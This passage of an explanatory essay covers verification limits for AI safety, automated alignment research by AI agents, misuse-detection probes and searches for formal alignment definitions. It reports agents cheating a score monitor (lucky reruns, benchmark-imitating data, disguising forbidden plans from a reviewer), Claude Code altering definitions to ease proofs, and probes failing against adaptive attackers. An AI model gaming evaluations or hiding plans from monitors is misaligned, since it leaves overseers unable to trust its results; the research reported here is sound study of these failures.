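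0.5 × a = 0.3, so a = 0.6

The agent apparently believes that A cures 60% of patients with the gene. The theorem extends this trick to much more complicated situations, provided the agent does nearly as well as possible after every such change.

The observer also had to assume that the agent cared only about curing patients. An agent that believed A cured 90% of patients with the gene, but valued a cure by B 1.5 times as much as a cure by A, would switch at the same point, because 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.5 × 0.3. The observer can't tell these two agents apart from their behaviour alone. The theorem assumes the agent's goal is known, but alignment researchers often want to find out what it is. Resolution's asymptotic guarantees also depend on their assumptions.

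### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. This is Rice's theorem, and it is usually what some people have in mind when they object that computers can't verify what programs will do, even in principle.

For example, no checker can always determine whether a program will ever open a safe, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Take any program M, and write a new program that first runs M in isolation and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe if and only if M stops, so checking it would determine whether M stops.

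*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved in November 2026. Running it for a million steps reveals nothing wrong.

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for allowing programs and one for refusing them, where every entry needs machine-checkable evidence. For a rule like "never open the safe", the rulebook for refusing programs can be complete, because anyone who watches a bad program for long enough will see it open the safe. The rulebook for allowing programs can't be complete for such a rule. For rules against leaking a secret, or rules that require an answer to every request, neither rulebook can be complete.

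These results are about all possible programs, but a developer needs a proof about only one. If someone deletes the instruction to open the safe from the Goldbach program, anyone can see that the program will never open it. If the conjecture is true, the old and new programs behave identically, so the old one was hard to verify because of how it was written. Rice's theorem didn't prevent Kaashoek and Zeldovich from verifying the xv6 operating system, because they only had to prove things about one kernel.

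Omohundro's gatekeeper avoids the problem by refusing any program without a valid proof. It will turn away some safe programs, but it won't admit one that breaks the formal rule. Pérez-Acle similarly concludes that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the undecidable cases were atypical and came from adversarial design. This is only partly reassuring because a misaligned AI might write such programs deliberately, though it would then have to find the required proof.

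*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that developers should build powerful AI from the start so that it provably meets human requirements. This is harder with neural networks, because developers train them instead of writing them line by line. A network that accepts prompts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to its answers. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, too many to check one by one. Pérez-Acle proves that when programs have a time limit, a checker can decide whether they follow any given rule, but a checker that is always right needs essentially the whole time limit for some programs.

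### Automated alignment researchers

Researchers can also settle for a score instead of a proof. Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which general-purpose AI agents did alignment research this way. The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, much as people may have to supervise superhuman AI.

A common score for this is the share of a performance gap that the training recovers. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. Researchers can compute this score because they already have the correct answers, which they might not have for a superhuman system. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*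 (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites the April study as evidence that automated researchers are prone to cheating.

In their own study, from August, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and writing a short paper about each before they saw any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Approved code trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate evaluator scored the model, and all five agents could build on the result. This is close to program search, since every candidate was a program and the agents improved on the best ones.

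For each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is 0, so agents couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified models that became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

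The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives these results for the winning methods:

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | stating something it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
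| Jailbreaks | answering a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | letting demographic groups drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | revealing or using personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | acquiring harmful or covert advantages | 41% |
| Hallucination | making claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | sounding confident when it doesn't know | 39% |
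| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it usually did so in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. Several benchmarks seem to have been necessary, because methods tuned on only one didn't generalize.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour.

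The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. A fairer test compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well.

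A second monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In 26 cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, they made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8, they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The count includes only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying very hard to evade it.

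In another experiment, closer to what AI companies might want, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Training on only about 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was both the target and the test, so it is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other measures.

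Chen and colleagues first wrote that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determined whether a fix worked. In the later version, they say that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance determine this, and they add "well-characterized" to the title. This is fairer, because people still chose what to measure. Agents have nothing to work towards if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

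The agents had to read papers, choose between methods and write training code. AlphaProof can't do any of these things, so the agents' success doesn't support the case for narrow systems.

### AlphaEvolve and AlphaPetri

In a May 2026 post on AlphaEvolve's uses, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team mentions "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" but gives no details. The team probably means a project to detect misuse of Gemini, since the post thanks several people who worked on it. The project's paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), uses probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. They need little extra compute because the model produces this activity anyway.

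A probe combines evidence from every token into one classification. Averaging works badly on long prompts, because ten suspicious tokens among 10,000 harmless ones barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead. They also gave AlphaEvolve an existing design to rewrite, with a score that combined false alarms and missed attacks. It found a probe that outperformed the baselines, and they describe this as an early positive result. Their wider findings informed the probes that DeepMind has deployed on Gemini. However, the new techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

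The score also depends on a human judgement about which errors matter more. Suppose one probe raises false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts and misses 10% of attacks, while another raises them on 0.1% and misses 30%. If the developers weight false alarms ten times as heavily as misses, the first probe has a total error of 10 × 1 + 10 = 20 and the second has 10 × 0.1 + 30 = 31, so the first is better. With a weight of fifty, the totals are 60 and 35, so the second is better. AlphaEvolve can optimize either score, but the developers have to choose the weight.

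*AlphaPetri* (2025), a LessWrong proposal with a pilot study, would use evolutionary search to write the prompts that start audits in Petri, a safety-testing tool. People currently write these prompts, which limits how many situations Petri can cover. Search suits this task because one genuine failure refutes the claim that a model never misbehaves. But a language model usually decides what counts as misbehaviour, so the search might find prompts that confuse this judge rather than prompts that cause real failures.

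### Could search find the definitions?

In all of these projects, people decided what success meant. Finding definitions for ideas that don't have any is harder. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, hopes that formalizing some intuitive concepts in AI security could make them as useful as entropy is in information theory.

One proposal for finding such concepts by machine assumes that many alignment problems, including corrigibility, have solutions that are simple in the way expected utility and logical induction are. Each solution would be a mathematical structure that a few theorems determine almost uniquely. It might be very hard to find, but experts could recognize it within days.

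An AI would search for structures that have many short, useful theorems. It would measure a theorem's usefulness by adding it to the assumptions and checking how often it helps prove or refute randomly generated mathematical statements. The rule that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) would probably score well. People would add their own requirements, look at the results and adjust the search.

By this measure, the most useful theorem would be 1 = 2, because everything follows from it. The search could avoid this by accepting only theorems that have a proof. A more serious problem is that the score has nothing to do with alignment. Random mathematical statements are rarely about trust or shutdown, so without human requirements to guide it, the search would mostly rediscover ordinary mathematics. Nobody knows how to write those requirements. Sceptics ask for an example that starts with "I want my AI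 to be trying to help me" and ends with a theorem. Human values also may not have a short description, in which case the assumption of simplicity would be wrong. Even the person who proposed the search warns that it could find a simple design for a dangerous AI, so its results should go only to people who won't rush to run them.

A more modest method is to state the requirements and leave the definition blank. The mathematician seeking funding on Manifund would do this in Lean for some definitions, if the surrounding theorems and lemmas pin down their meaning well enough. A prover could look for a definition that meets all the requirements. But suppose the requirements for trust are that every agent trusts itself, that if A trusts B and B trusts C then A trusts C, and that the bank doesn't trust the thief. The definition "each agent trusts only itself" meets all three and is useless. The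 mathematician has already seen Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove, so a search would probably find loopholes like this one.

The problem in Levine's survey whose solution is a definition would be a good test. Singular learning theory measures how simple a solution is by how quickly the set of almost equally good parameters shrinks as the tolerance ε decreases. If the loss is w², the values of w with a loss of at most ε form an interval of length 2√ε, which shrinks to zero as ε does. But training often slows down near a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. If the loss is x² − y², every point with |y| ≥ |x| has a loss of at most 0. These points fill half of any square centred on the saddle, however small ε is, so the usual definition fails.

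Levine suggests counting only the points whose loss differs from the saddle's by at most ε. The problem is to find the right definition, compute it for a simple type of network, and prove or refute that the resulting number rises each time training moves to a lower loss. A program search could propose definitions and test them on simulated training runs. However, if the evaluator rewarded definitions whose number rises, the search might find one whose number always rises for reasons unrelated to learning, and the conjecture would be true only because the definition was chosen to make it true.

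Machines also have to propose answers, as five of Levine's eight problems require. *Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 457 problems, most of them from a university mathematics competition. When GPT-4.1 was given the answer to a problem, it included that answer correctly in a formal statement 79% of the time. When it had to work out the answer itself, this fell to 27%. Having the model first plan in both prose and Lean raised the figure to about 56%, which suggests that it often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. GPT-4.1 is now far behind the best models, so the gap may be much smaller today.

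Lean can confirm that a conjecture is true without showing that it fully answers the question. If someone asks for the real roots of x² − 4x, a system could prove that 0 is a root and omit 4. Another of Levine's problems is to determine when a common interpretability tool recovers the features a network uses. A system might prove that some condition guarantees this, and Lean would accept the proof even if no real network met the condition.
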